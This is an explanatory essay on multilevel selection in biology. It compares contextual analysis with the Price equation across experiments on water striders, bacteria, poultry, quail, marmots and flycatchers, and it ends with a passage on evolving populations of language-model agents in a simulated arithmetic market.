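Eldakar and Gallup chose contextual analysis to avoid counting individual selection as a group effect. The standardized individual coefficient was 0.393 and the group coefficient was −0.485, so aggressive males in unaggressive pools did best.

The group coefficient is larger, but it contributed less to selection on aggression. A separate regression on a male's own aggression explained 3.6 per cent of the variation in fitness, which implies a correlation of about 0.19. For this to agree with the two coefficients, the standard deviation of the pool averages must be about 0.42 times that of individual aggression. Multiplying the group coefficient by this ratio gives its contribution to the correlation, and the same figures also give the Price terms:

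| Method | Individual or within-group part | Group or between-group part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual analysis | +0.39 | −0.20 | +0.19 |
| Multilevel Price equation | +0.32 | −0.13 | +0.19 |

Both methods show selection for aggression within pools and against it between them, so the result does not depend on which definition of group selection one uses. However, there were only six pools, and the regression treats all 30 males as independent, which probably makes the group coefficient look more certain than it is. The difference in output between the two kinds of pool was still significant when the researchers treated each pool as one observation.

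The total of +0.19 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fitness was highest for males of intermediate aggression. Eldakar and Gallup call this stabilising selection, which favours middle values over extremes, and attribute it to the opposing effects within and between pools.

But two straight-line effects need something more to produce a peak in the middle, such as the most aggressive males also living in especially aggressive pools. In this experiment, no male in a less aggressive pool scored above 10.4, while some in the other pools scored over 20. The way the researchers assigned males to pools may therefore have helped create the peak.

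The isolated pools also come close to the test that Thies and Watson proposed for water striders. A male's fitness still depended on how aggressive his companions were, which would suggest that males were competing for the remaining females. But competition for a fixed number of offspring could not have reduced the pool's total output. Eldakar and Gallup suspect that harassed females eat less and so produce fewer eggs over time. If so, male aggression affects the group's output through the females' health as well as their movement, and blocking only one of these effects would not show which statistical method is right.

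### Whether natural groups differ enough

These experiments show what happens when groups differ by a given amount, but the researchers chose that amount. Going by the intended proportions, about a third of the variance among the cells in Chuang's ten mixed cultures lay between cultures. Natural groups would differ that much if each grew from about three cells, but much less if each grew from a hundred. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) makes the same criticism of an experiment on another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*. The researchers measured growth in groups whose composition they had chosen, then used those compositions to describe the population's structure.

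Biologists also cannot simply apply the measured coefficients to groups with other compositions. Smith and Inglis (2021), in *Evaluating kin and group selection as tools for quantitative analysis*, reanalyzed 80 data sets from 20 studies in which researchers had mixed microbial strains in set proportions. The usual straight-line models almost always fitted poorly, and some predicted negative numbers of cells. When a straight line is the wrong shape for the data, its coefficients change with the mixture of groups even if the biology stays the same. In many of the data sets, selection within groups was strong but composition had little effect on total output, so the conflict in Chuang's cultures may not be typical.

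Eldakar and Gallup report that the differences they imposed between groups of water striders were within the range seen in field populations and in laboratory populations that could move freely. In the freely moving populations, females gathered near calmer males, which increased the differences between groups. Movement can therefore renew these differences in striders, as small numbers of founders do in bacteria.

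The evidence for microbes is less consistent. *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota* compares many species of human gut bacteria and finds that relatedness predicts how many genes they have for cooperation. This suggests that natural groups can differ enough for shared benefits to matter. But O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018), in *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation*, found that relatedness did not affect cooperation when *P. aeruginosa* lived in a complex community. In their model, relatedness within a species matters less when other species can use the same substance, which could explain the result. Laboratory experiments with only two strains do not include those other species.

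## Breeding experiments and the response to selection among groups

The Price terms for selection and the coefficients b1 and b2 describe which parents leave more offspring in one generation. To predict evolution, a biologist also has to know what the offspring inherit. When a bacterium that makes a signal molecule divides, both daughter cells make it too, so a difference in growth soon changes the population. Animals resemble their parents less closely. If the heaviest quail in a flock are heavy only because they reached the food first, breeding from them may not make the next generation heavier. Goodnight (2005) makes a similar point about inheritance in *Multilevel selection*, finding that Hamilton's rule combines group selection, individual selection and heritability.

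The breeder's equation accounts for heredity, but it assumes that an individual's genes affect only its own trait. This assumption fails when individuals compete. *Associative Effects*, a textbook chapter on breeding, describes a 1963 study of barley in which the varieties that yielded most in mixed plots yielded less when each grew alone, while those that yielded least in the mixture had the highest yields alone. A farmer who saved seed from the most productive plants in a mixed plot would have chosen the ones that suppressed their neighbours.

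### Genes that affect other individuals

In 1967 the geneticist B. Griffing divided an animal's influence into a direct effect on its own trait and an "associative" effect on the traits of others. Biologists now call the heritable part of the associative effect an indirect genetic effect. Let D be the effect of an animal's genes on its own trait, and S the effect of those genes on the trait of each groupmate. In a group of n, an animal's trait is the sum of its own D, the S of each of the n − 1 others, and environmental effects.

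Its genes therefore act once on itself and n − 1 times on others. Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk, in *Multilevel selection 1* (2007), built a theory of selection on this sum, the total breeding value:

T = D + (n − 1)S

Suppose a hen in a cage of five has genes that make her lay 10 more eggs a year but also make her aggressive, so that each of her four cagemates lays 3 fewer. Her total breeding value is 10 − (4 × 3) = −2.

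Hens without these genes lay 200 eggs each when they live together, and every daughter inherits her mother's genes exactly. If each cage holds one carrier and four other hens, the carrier lays 210 eggs and the others lay 197 each, so the flock averages 199.6. A breeder who keeps only the best layers keeps the carriers. Their daughters fill whole cages, where each hen loses 3 eggs to each of her four cagemates and lays 200 + 10 − 12 = 198, so choosing the best layers has lowered the average by 1.6 eggs.

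The Price equation gives the same result. The chosen mothers laid 10.4 more eggs than the flock average, so the selection term, divided by mean fitness, is +10.4. Each daughter lays 12 fewer eggs than her mother did, because she has four aggressive cagemates and her mother had none. The transmission term is therefore −12, even though the genes passed on perfectly.

The total breeding value can also change with group size. In a cage of four, the same hen would have a value of +1 if she still reduced each cagemate's laying by 3 eggs. But if she did her damage by eating food that would have produced 12 eggs, her three cagemates would share the same total loss and her value would stay at −2.

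In contests for dominance, every fight has one winner and one loser, so breeding from winners cannot raise the average number of wins. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) lists estimates for red deer. The usual method gives dominance a heritability of 10 per cent, but the variance of total breeding values is only 3 per cent of the variance in dominance. Similarly, in the ponds that each feed 16 young, better competitors would not increase the number of young.

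More often, indirect effects add heritable variation. For survival in hens, *Associative Effects* gives a heritability of 7 per cent without the effects of cagemates and 20 per cent with them. Wade, Bijma and colleagues (2010), in *Group selection and social evolution in domesticated animals*, call this extra part "hidden heritability". With indirect effects included, heritability can exceed 100 per cent, because T includes effects that appear only in other animals' records.

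### How relatedness and group performance change the response

A breeder can take cagemates into account by ranking animals on an index:

I = own performance + g × (sum of groupmates' performance)

If g is 0, only an animal's own performance counts. If g is 1, all members of a group have the same score, so the breeder keeps or rejects whole groups. Griffing derived parts of the formula for the expected response, and Bijma, Wade and others developed its general form in 2007 and 2008:

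Response = (i / σI) × {[g + r + (n − 2)gr] Var(T) + (1 − g)(1 − r) Cov(D, T)}

Here r is the relatedness between members of a group, and σI is the standard deviation of the index. The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average. The expression in curly brackets is the covariance between the index and the total breeding value. It is simplest when the breeder uses only individual records or only whole groups:

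| | Unrelated groupmates | Groupmates with relatedness r |
|---|---|---|
| Own performance only (g = 0) | Cov(D, T) | r Var(T) + (1 − r) Cov(D, T) |
| Whole groups (g = 1) | Var(T) | [1 + (n − 1)r] Var(T) |

An animal's own record includes D but not its effect on others. Among unrelated animals, the record therefore predicts T only as well as D does, and Cov(D, T) can be negative. A group's total includes every member's full T, so the response to selecting whole groups depends on Var(T), which cannot be negative. If groupmates are relatives, an animal's own record also contains information about its S, because relatives with similar genes affect its performance.

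For the aggressive hens, Var(T) is 4 times the variance in carrying the genes, and Cov(D, T) is −20 times that variance. Choosing the best layers raises egg production only if r is greater than five sixths, so even full sisters, with a relatedness of one half, are not related closely enough. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold: a hen without the genes gives up 10 eggs and spares her cagemates 12, so the peaceful type spreads when 12r is greater than 10. If the hens are unrelated, the same threshold applies to g.

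Relatedness and group weight are interchangeable inside the curly brackets, but not in the whole formula, because g also changes σI. Ellen and colleagues used genetic estimates from real hens to predict how many days of survival a flock would gain per generation, with i set to 1:

| Hens and method | Unrelated | Half sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbred, individual selection | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
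| Crossbred, group selection | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |
| Purebred, individual selection | +9.7 | +12.6 | +15.5 |
| Purebred, group selection | +9.6 | +16.1 | +22.1 |

Among the crossbreds, hens with genes for long life tended to shorten their cagemates' lives, so individual selection among unrelated hens would backfire. The purebreds showed no such conflict, and group selection offered no advantage unless the hens were related.

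Group selection can also waste information. If animals are unrelated and do not affect one another, selecting among groups of n animals produces 1/√n of the response to individual selection, or 45 per cent in groups of five and 20 per cent in groups of 25. The best weight therefore depends on the genetic variances, the group size and the relatedness. *Associative Effects* shows that if effects on groupmates vary enough, the best index can give an animal's own performance a negative weight. A bird's high score may then be due mainly to helpful companions, in which case the bird deserves less of the credit for the group's success.

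### What b1 and b2 contribute to the prediction

A breeder's index is a rule for fitness, so it has an individual coefficient and a group coefficient. Let z now be an animal's performance and Z its group's average. The groupmates' total is nZ − z, so

I = (1 − g)z + gnZ

If an animal has c more offspring for each extra point on the index, contextual analysis gives b1 = c(1 − g) and b2 = cgn. Selection of individuals (g = 0) makes b2 zero, and selection of whole groups (g = 1) makes b1 zero. A breeder who ranks hens by their difference from the cage average uses g = −1/(n − 1), which makes b2 equal to −b1, as in soft selection.

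These coefficients do not contain D or S. Two flocks could have the same b1 and b2 but respond in opposite directions, because aggression might help the best layers in one flock and not in the other. Contextual analysis therefore measures only how selection acts on performance, and the response also depends on the genetic terms.

D and S correspond to the two slopes only in a different regression, where fitness is the number of eggs and z is 1 for a carrier of the aggressive genes. A hen then lays 200 + 13z − 15Z eggs. In the neighbour approach, these slopes become an effect of +10 on the hen herself and a total effect of −12 on the others. The slopes b1 and b2 sum to −2, which is both the total breeding value and the Price equation's between-group slope.

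### Selecting whole groups of beetles and hens

Michael Wade tested group selection in the 1970s with the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. As *Associative Effects* describes the experiment, he founded 48 populations with 16 unrelated beetles each and counted them after 37 days. To select for large populations, he took sets of 16 beetles from the largest population until he had used it up, then from the next largest, and so on until he had 48 new populations. For the controls, he chose the parent populations at random. The selected populations became significantly larger than the controls, and their beetles ate one another less. Selection for small populations also worked, according to Ellen and colleagues, but individual selection did not produce the intended change.

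Each new population had a single parent population, and larger populations founded more new ones, so this was multilevel selection of the second kind. Keeping each set of founders together can also preserve combinations of genes that random mating between groups would break up. The formula for the index does not include these combinations, so the beetle experiment shows that groups can respond to selection but is not a close test of the formula.

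Charles Goodnight found a similar contrast in cress plants grown in groups of 16. Group selection for larger leaves increased leaf area. *Associative Effects* says that individual selection reduced leaf area, while Ellen and colleagues say only that it had no effect.

The experiment on hens had the most practical importance. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996) describes selection that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, whose hens peck and sometimes kill their cagemates. Muir housed the daughters of each father together in a cage of nine, and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Annual mortality in these cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. *Associative Effects* also reports large increases in eggs per hen and total egg mass.

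Some of the fall in mortality could have come from changes in the hens' surroundings between generations. Comparison with the unselected hens cannot rule this out, because those hens lived alone and had no cagemates to peck them. In a more convincing comparison in the seventh generation, researchers housed selected, unselected and commercial hens in the same kind of shared cage, and the selected hens had significantly better plumage.

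The early generations also improved by more than the difference between the chosen parents and the flock average. Ordinary heritability alone could not produce this, so it is good evidence for indirect effects. But each cage held one family, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of selecting cages from the effect of housing relatives together.

Later tests produced less regular results. Ellen and colleagues bred hens for survival over six generations at a commercial company, choosing individually housed birds by how long their caged relatives lived. They expected survival to increase by 1.3 to 5 days per generation. In the three generations with an unselected group for comparison, the selected hens lived 13 days longer, 12 days less and 19 days longer. The researchers consider this consistent with the theory on average, but such variable results would also be consistent with many other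 predictions. They add that cannibalism is very sensitive to light, crowding and climate.

Another team bred two lines of pigs for different effects on their penmates' growth. The lines should have differed in growth by 14 grams a day but did not, although pigs bred for better effects bit one another less. The team had limited harmful behaviour to protect the animals' welfare, which may have removed the difference in growth.

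### Quail housed with relatives or strangers

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, tested the formula more directly. They bred two lines of quail for weight at 43 days in cages of 16. The birds in each cage all had the same father in one line and all had different fathers in the other. For both lines, the researchers fed the birds once a day from a short trough, recorded those that died early as weighing nothing, and chose parents with the same statistical method.

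That method uses relatives' records to estimate each bird's genes more accurately. When the relatives share a cage, it also gives weight to the cage's performance, equivalent to g = 0.23. When they live in different cages, g is zero. Changing the housing therefore changed both r and g.

| Line | Predicted gain per step | Observed gain per step | Mortality in later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives together | 1.8 g | 1.30 ± 0.31 g | 6.6% |
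| Strangers together | 0.1 g | 0.13 ± 0.40 g | 8.5% |

The experiment lasted 18 steps, with five steps to a generation. Weights dropped sharply at the sixth step because of a bad batch of vitamins, but this affected both lines, so comparing them removes its effect. Deaths explain only a small part of the difference in gain. For birds of about 100 grams, the extra deaths among strangers would lower the average weight by about 2 grams, while the two slopes imply a difference of about 20 grams by the end.

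The genetic estimates behind the predicted advantage were Var(D) = 24.6, Cov(D, S) = −1.2 and Var(S) = 1.04. They give Cov(D, T) = 24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6 and Var(T) = 222.6. The expression in curly brackets is 6.6 for strangers and about 290 for relatives. More than half of the 290 comes from the term (n − 2)gr, which is zero unless the groupmates are related and the breeder gives weight to the group.

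The observed gains did not differ significantly from the predictions. However, Muir's original 2005 estimates put Cov(D, T) at −48.8, which predicts that weight would fall among strangers. Muir and colleagues adjusted those estimates because birds in one cage share an environment, and assumed that the error was similar in size to one found in earlier work. The correction is reasonable, but it changed the sign of the prediction for strangers, so the close match there is weaker evidence than it would have been if the prediction had been fixed in advance.

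In two earlier lines from the same population, breeders tried to estimate D and S separately. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports that selection on total breeding value added 0.52 grams per hatch, while selection on direct effects alone added nothing and raised mortality. The 0.52-gram gain was smaller than theory predicted, which *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* attributes mainly to errors in the genetic estimates. The breeders got better results by housing relatives together, which did not require estimating S.

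### What a breeder can show about nature

A critic can accept all these results and still object that selecting whole cages shows only that groups can respond to selection, not that nature ever selects them this way. Muir and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection when they write that classical group selection works best if groups are small, contain close relatives, rarely exchange members and sometimes die out completely, and that most biologists consider this combination rare.

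They argue that the milder form may be common, because their calculations for quail give nearly the full response to group selection at g = 0.2 if groupmates are at least half siblings. But the 0.2 applies to each of 15 companions, so a bird's number of offspring would depend three times as much on its companions' average weight as on its own. In contextual analysis, b2 would be four times b1. Biologists would have to measure b1 and b2 in wild populations to find out whether such a ratio is common.

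The genetic values may not carry over either. Female water striders in a stream leave aggressive companions, but caged quail cannot, so cages may exaggerate the harm one animal does to others. A breeder also decides which animals live together in every generation, whereas in nature relatives stay together only if they disperse little or recognize one another. Cleaning the cages also removes effects that could reach later generations, whereas wild animals may leave behind lasting changes to soil or burrows. *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, a theoretical study, examines how the total breeding value applies when effects last across generations.

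Beetles, cress and hens all responded to selection among groups within a few generations, sometimes when individual selection failed. These results are evidence against one objection to group selection, that differences between groups might not be heritable enough to produce a response.

Plants provide some evidence that the same conflict exists outside breeding programmes. Dudley compares the opposing effects of height within and between stands with the history of crop breeding. Breeders raised yields per field by developing dwarf varieties that put less growth into their stems. Short stands have a similar advantage over tall ones, although in crops breeders made the change.

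The strength of selection in nature may also vary from year to year, whereas a breeder can apply the same index in every generation. Björklund and Gustafsson (2013), in *The importance of selection at the level of the pair*, studied wild collared flycatchers for 25 years and found clear evidence in only five of those years that a bird's success depended on how its traits combined with its mate's.

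## Measurements in wild populations

In a wild population, biologists don't control which individuals live together or which of them reproduce. They record where each individual lives, what its companions are like and how well it survives or reproduces, then estimate b1 and b2 from those records.

According to *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (Marín, Clark and colleagues, 2026), the first contextual analysis of a natural population was a 1995 study of jewelweed by Stevens and colleagues. Jewelweed has closed flowers that fertilize themselves and open flowers that insects pollinate. A plant's own traits and those of its neighbours both affected its survival and the number of seeds from its closed flowers, but only its own traits affected the number of seeds from its open flowers. If Stevens and colleagues had counted only the seeds from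 open flowers, they would have found no group selection.

Biologists have since applied the method to birds, squirrels, insects and people. Moorad (2013) used 55 years of records from Utah on men and women who had several mates. Costello and colleagues (2023) measured social connections in forked fungus beetles, but the beetles lived in captivity, in groups of fixed size.

### Nineteen years of marmots

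*Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* is the most detailed field study of social behaviour. It covers yellow-bellied marmots, large ground squirrels that hibernate for about seven months of the year. The researchers observed seven colony sites along five kilometres of a valley in Colorado from 2003 to 2022. They marked each marmot's fur with dye to recognize it from a distance, and recorded which marmots groomed, greeted or played with each other between April and June.

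Marmot groups have no visible boundaries, so the researchers defined them by shared space. Two marmots counted as associates if they used the same burrow, or if observers saw or trapped them at the same place within a day. An algorithm then sorted each animal into one group per year. This produced 180 groups (the article's introduction gives 172) of 2 to 35 members, averaging about eight.

Adult males did not fit this scheme well because they often mate with females from several groups. The researchers therefore included each male in the network of every group where he had interacted with a member, but analyzed his survival using only his original group. As a result, the groups partly overlap, and one sociable male can change the measured structure of several.

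The researchers measured four aspects of social life, each with one trait for the individual and a matching trait for its group:

| | Individual trait | Group trait |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Number of partners | Share of possible relationships that exist |
| Closeness | How few links separate the marmot from all other members | How few links separate members on average |
| Cohesion | How firmly the marmot's relationships tie it to its cluster and group | How few relationships would split the group if they ended |
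| Clustering | Share of the marmot's partners that also interact with one another | Share of connected trios in which all three interact |

They used four measures of fitness: survival through the summer, survival through hibernation, whether a female weaned any young, and how many she weaned if she weaned any. They did not measure male reproduction, which depends mostly on dominance, body condition and how long a male keeps his position.

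Because males and females, and adults and yearlings, live differently, the researchers fitted eight separate regressions. Two covered the reproduction of adult females, four covered hibernation survival (one for each combination of age and sex), and two covered the summer survival of adult males and adult females. The regressions used between 109 yearly records, for adult males in hibernation, and 363, for adult females in summer. All eight controlled for group size, body mass and whether the colony was in the higher or lower part of the valley. The researchers left both connectivity traits out of the six survival regressions because they overlapped too much with the other network traits.

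The table shows the significant marmot results, with jewelweed and the captive beetles for comparison.

| Population | Group | Trait | Fitness measure | Individual coefficient | Group coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewelweed | Plants within a circle 25 cm in radius | Size | Survival or seeds | Weaker | Stronger, with the opposite sign |
| Forked fungus beetles | Captive groups of fixed size | Connectedness | Reproductive success | Positive in males | Negative in females |
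| Marmots, adult females | Animals that share space | Connectivity | Reproductive success | Negative | Not significant |
| Marmots, adult females | Animals that share space | Closeness | Reproductive success | Positive | Not significant |
| Marmots, adult females | Animals that share space | Clustering | Hibernation survival | Not significant | Negative |
| Marmots, adult females | Animals that share space | Cohesion | Hibernation survival | Not significant | Positive |
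| Marmots, yearling males | Animals that share space | Cohesion | Hibernation survival | Not significant | Positive |
| Marmots, adult males | Animals that share space | Closeness | Hibernation survival | Not significant | Negative |

No network trait predicted summer survival or the hibernation survival of yearling females. The researchers suggest that members of a cohesive group start hibernating at the same time and keep one another warm. They were surprised to find no effect in summer, because predators cause 98 per cent of summer deaths and protection from predators is one likely reason that marmots live in groups.

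#### Whether the effects conflict

In groups A and B, a single trait lowered its bearer's fitness relative to its companions but raised the fitness of everyone in the group. Only the jewelweed results show this pattern. In the beetles, the positive and negative effects occurred in different sexes. In the marmots, the significant individual effects were on reproduction and the significant group effects were on survival, so none of the eight regressions showed both kinds of effect for the same animals and the same measure of fitness.

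The researchers had decided in advance to accept significant effects at both levels as suggestive evidence of multilevel selection, even if the effects involved different traits or circumstances. That is reasonable as a first test, but they also describe selection at the two levels as antagonistic. This is a stronger claim than the table supports, because a female with few partners in a cohesive group would do well by both measures.

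#### Comparing the strengths

The average coefficient was 0.76 (standard error 0.26) for individual traits and 1.03 (standard error 0.43) for group traits. The researchers conclude that selection on group structure was at least as strong as selection on individual behaviour, and later write that they found stronger selection on groups. The first conclusion is safer because, if the two averages are independent, the difference of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.5 and could easily be due to chance.

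The two averages also mix different kinds of effect, so equal coefficients can correspond to very different changes in fitness. In a survival regression, a coefficient of 1.03 means that one more unit of the trait multiplies the odds of survival by 2.8. This would raise a marmot's chance of survival from 50 to 74 per cent, or from 90 to 96 per cent. In the regression for the number of young, the same coefficient would multiply the number of young by 2.8.

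We also cannot use the group coefficients to calculate how much group selection changed the marmots' sociability. A group trait Y contributes b2 Cov(Y, z) to the change in an individual trait z. The researchers measured each marmot's position relative to the rest of its group, so z averages zero in every group and therefore has zero covariance with any group trait. Living in a cohesive group may help marmots survive the winter, but this would spread sociable behaviour only if marmots in cohesive groups were more sociable than marmots elsewhere and the behaviour were heritable. Earlier work on this population estimated its heritability at only 0.11.

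#### Which results are likely to last

The two reproduction regressions each included eight network traits and the six survival regressions each included six, giving 52 network coefficients, half for individuals and half for groups. If none of the traits mattered, about 1.3 coefficients at each level would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The table contains two significant coefficients for individuals and four for groups.

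When the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, some of the group results lost their significance. They report that evidence of multilevel selection remained, but they do not say in the main text which group measures lost significance. The two results for cohesion seem the most credible because, unlike the other four, they had already appeared in an earlier analysis of the same population that looked at group structure alone. That earlier analysis is not fully independent confirmation, though, since both analyses cover the same colonies.

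The p-values may also be too low. The regressions account for repeated records of the same marmot and for differences between years, but not for the tendency of marmots that share a burrow system to survive or die together.

### Pairs of flycatchers

Björklund and Gustafsson studied the smallest possible group, a breeding pair, using data on 5,276 pairs of collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Gotland between 1981 and 2005. The traits were each parent's age and wing length, and fitness was the number of a pair's young that returned to breed the following year.

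These data cannot show how the multilevel Price equation and contextual analysis differ in a natural population, because the two methods always agree about strictly monogamous pairs. Both parents have the same number of young, so the slope of fitness on any trait is zero within pairs. The within-group term of the Price equation and b1 are therefore both zero, and both methods attribute all the selection to the pair. They would do so even if only the female's wing length affected the number of young, because her mate would have the same number as she did.

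About a third of broods contain some young fathered by a male outside the pair. Björklund and Gustafsson used the two years for which they had parentage data to estimate that the scope for selection within pairs was about 6 per cent of the scope for selection between pairs.

They therefore used a stricter test of selection on pairs, checking whether the effect of one parent's trait depends on a trait of the other. For each year, they compared four regressions: one with the male's traits, one with the female's, one with both, and one with both plus the interactions between male and female traits. They scored each regression on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra terms.

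The regression with both parents' traits but no interactions was the best or second best in 22 of the 25 years. Adding interactions clearly improved the result in five years, and in nine others the regression with interactions was not significantly worse than the best one. On average, all the terms together explained 13.2 per cent of the variation in fitness. Interactions between mates accounted for 3.0 percentage points of this, and the linear effects of single traits for 6.2.

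The interactions were not consistent from year to year. The most common one, between the female's wing length and the male's age, had a positive coefficient in 1988 and a negative one in 1990, 1998, 2002 and 2005. Two traits in each parent give four possible interactions a year, or 100 over the whole study, so about five could look significant by chance. Björklund and Gustafsson found 11, so some are probably real, but it is hard to know which.

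Selection also varied with the weather. When April was warm, fewer young returned to breed and selection was stronger, perhaps because the insects the birds feed their young peaked too early. A biologist who studied these birds for only two or three years could have concluded either that combinations of mates were important or that they did not matter.

A favoured combination is also unlikely to last. Only 17 of the 5,276 pairs bred together in two consecutive years, and their young formed new pairs with other birds. Selection on pairs can affect which genes become more common, but offspring do not inherit the pairing that made their parents successful.

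### How often individual and group effects oppose each other

Marín and colleagues looked for every published measurement of selection at more than one level. They found 280 studies, 100 in natural populations and 180 experiments. Of the 100 field studies and the later marmot study, 26 used contextual analysis, and the reviewers could extract coefficients from 21 of them.

They report that individual and group selection sometimes act in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions, but do not count how often each occurs. They give jewelweed as an example in which group selection opposed individual selection and was stronger. Donohue (2004) found that the two had similar strengths and acted in the same direction, and Bolstad and colleagues (2012) found that individual selection was much stronger.

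In a preprint of their review, Marín and colleagues named ten contextual analyses in which individual selection was stronger than group selection, including the studies of Dupont's larks and of forked fungus beetles in the wild. The preprint had coefficients from 19 studies, so individual selection was stronger in at least half of them. Yet the preprint's abstract described the strength of selection as comparable across levels. The published abstract omits that sentence.

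Any such count depends on how each study scaled its traits, as the comparison did in the original eight-member example. The reviewers plotted coefficients from all 21 studies on one axis, but the plot alone doesn't show whether a large coefficient reflects strong selection or a different choice of units.

The 21 studies are also less uniform than the description "natural populations" suggests. They include the captive beetles and the water striders that Eldakar and Gallup placed in pools. Researchers chose the groups in those studies, though the results may still be sound.

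The studies also define group selection differently. Laiolo and Obeso require that a group's average trait affect how many individuals the group contributes, which excludes soft selection. The marmot researchers count any effect of a group's trait on individual fitness, and do not claim that groups differ in fitness. If marmots competed for a fixed number of warm places to hibernate, a significant group coefficient would be evidence of group selection only under the marmot researchers' definition.

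#### Studies that are missing from the record

Biologists have studied multilevel selection in many species, as the total of 280 shows, but that total is not a measure of how common group selection is, partly because of how the reviewers chose the studies. They started with 414 empirical papers from their main search and removed 166 whose authors called group selection only a possible or plausible explanation. One of those removed was a study of social spider sex ratios whose author thought more research was needed. Removing uncertain cases makes the remaining evidence clearer, but it also leaves almost only studies that report selection at more than one level.

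Marín and colleagues acknowledge that journals probably favour positive results and that their search missed some studies that found no selection above the individual. Their search terms may have added to the problem, because a biologist who measures the effect of neighbours and finds none has little reason to put "group selection" in the title or abstract. The database does include two studies, both of marmots, in which group traits had little or no effect.

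Biologists who have already measured individual selection in many species for other reasons could produce a better estimate by adding the average trait value of each individual's neighbours to their regressions and publishing every coefficient. The results would then not depend on who expected to find a group effect.

### Other explanations for a group coefficient

A group coefficient estimated in the field can be statistically well supported and still not measure the effect of the group's trait, because individuals in the same group also share other influences on fitness. The direction of the resulting error depends on what they share.

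Rich soil, for example, can make plants both taller and more fertile, which makes b2 too high if the regression leaves out soil. Differences in soil would tend to hide the harm from tall neighbours that Dudley describes rather than create it, so the harm could be greater than the estimate.

Crowding is a more serious problem, because it works in the other direction. Many plants grow longer stems when they have close neighbours, and each crowded plant also gets less water and fewer nutrients. Suppose that plants in sparse patches average 30 centimetres in height and 50 seeds, and that plants in dense patches average 40 centimetres and 30 seeds. Within each patch, a plant that is one centimetre taller produces one more seed. The slope is +1 within patches and −2 between them, so b2 is −2 − 1 = −3. Contextual analysis would attribute a loss of three seeds per plant to each extra centimetre in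 the neighbours' average height, even if competition for water and nutrients at the roots caused the whole difference between patches.

Adding density to the regression can separate these explanations, but only if some dense patches have short plants or some sparse patches have tall ones. A biologist could create such patches by planting dwarf and tall varieties at the same density.

The marmot study adjusted for group size and elevation, but not for colony site. A site with many connected burrows might help marmots form a cohesive group and also give them better places to hibernate, in which case group cohesion would predict survival without causing it.

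#### Animals that choose their companions

Animals can also sort themselves into groups according to their health or experience. Most male marmots and about half of the females leave home as yearlings. If weak animals tend to end up in loosely connected groups, members of those groups will die more often in winter even if group structure has no effect on survival. The regressions for hibernation survival control for body mass in August, which predicts survival. This removes some of the difference, but two marmots of the same weight can still differ in age, disease or parasites.

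Movement also affects measured survival. The researchers counted a marmot as a survivor if they saw or trapped it again, so an adult that left the valley would count as dead even if it was alive elsewhere. A group whose members rarely leave could therefore appear to improve their survival. The researchers excluded yearlings from the summer analysis because too many disappear by moving away.

The researchers recorded social behaviour in spring, so deaths in hibernation the following winter could not have changed the network. But the spring observations overlapped with pregnancy and nursing. Females with fewer social partners may have reproduced better because relationships take time and energy, as the researchers suggest, or females with young in their burrows may have had less time for others.

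The researchers call for experiments that change the composition of groups. Moving a few marmots between colonies would test whether the same animal does better in a more cohesive group. But the move could also break up relationships and disturb both groups, so biologists would need to catch other marmots and return them to their own colonies for comparison.

#### Survival and reproduction are only parts of fitness

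Few field studies measure an individual's total contribution to later generations. Most measure survival over one season, the number of seeds, or the number of young in one year, and a trait can increase one of these while reducing another.

Earlier studies of the same marmots suggest that this happens. Females in more connected groups had fewer young, but members of such groups were more likely to survive the winter. Suppose a female in a loosely connected group has a 0.7 chance of surviving the year and leaves an average of 0.8 daughters alive at the end of it, while a female in a tightly connected group has a 0.8 chance of surviving and leaves 0.6 daughters. If survivors and daughters count equally, the first contributes an average of 1.5 females to the next year and the second contributes 1.4. Connected groups would therefore appear to benefit their members in a study of survival but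 harm them in a study of total contributions.

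## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Researchers who simulate a population of AI agents can know exactly how many descendants each agent leaves, because their program makes every copy and can record its parent. Field biologists rarely have this information for an animal's whole lifetime. An agent here is a large language model (a program trained to produce text) together with written instructions, called the system prompt. Many agents can run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. If the program copies the prompts of successful agents more often, the population's average behaviour can evolve even though the model never changes.

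### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents for 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents tried the same problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. An agent could write out its working before it submitted an answer, and the researchers measured how much it wrote in tokens (words or pieces of words).

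Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500, so three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a new agent. In the token condition, mistakes cost nothing but each token cost one unit. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth.

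The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a varied copy of a parent, picked at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. The same model made the copy by rewriting the parent's prompt. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model what the market paid for, and the agents got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The agents therefore could not have worked out a strategy for the market.

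A third, neutral condition had no money. The program removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents of their replacements at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end | Largest founder's share of the final population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
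| Accuracy rewarded | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
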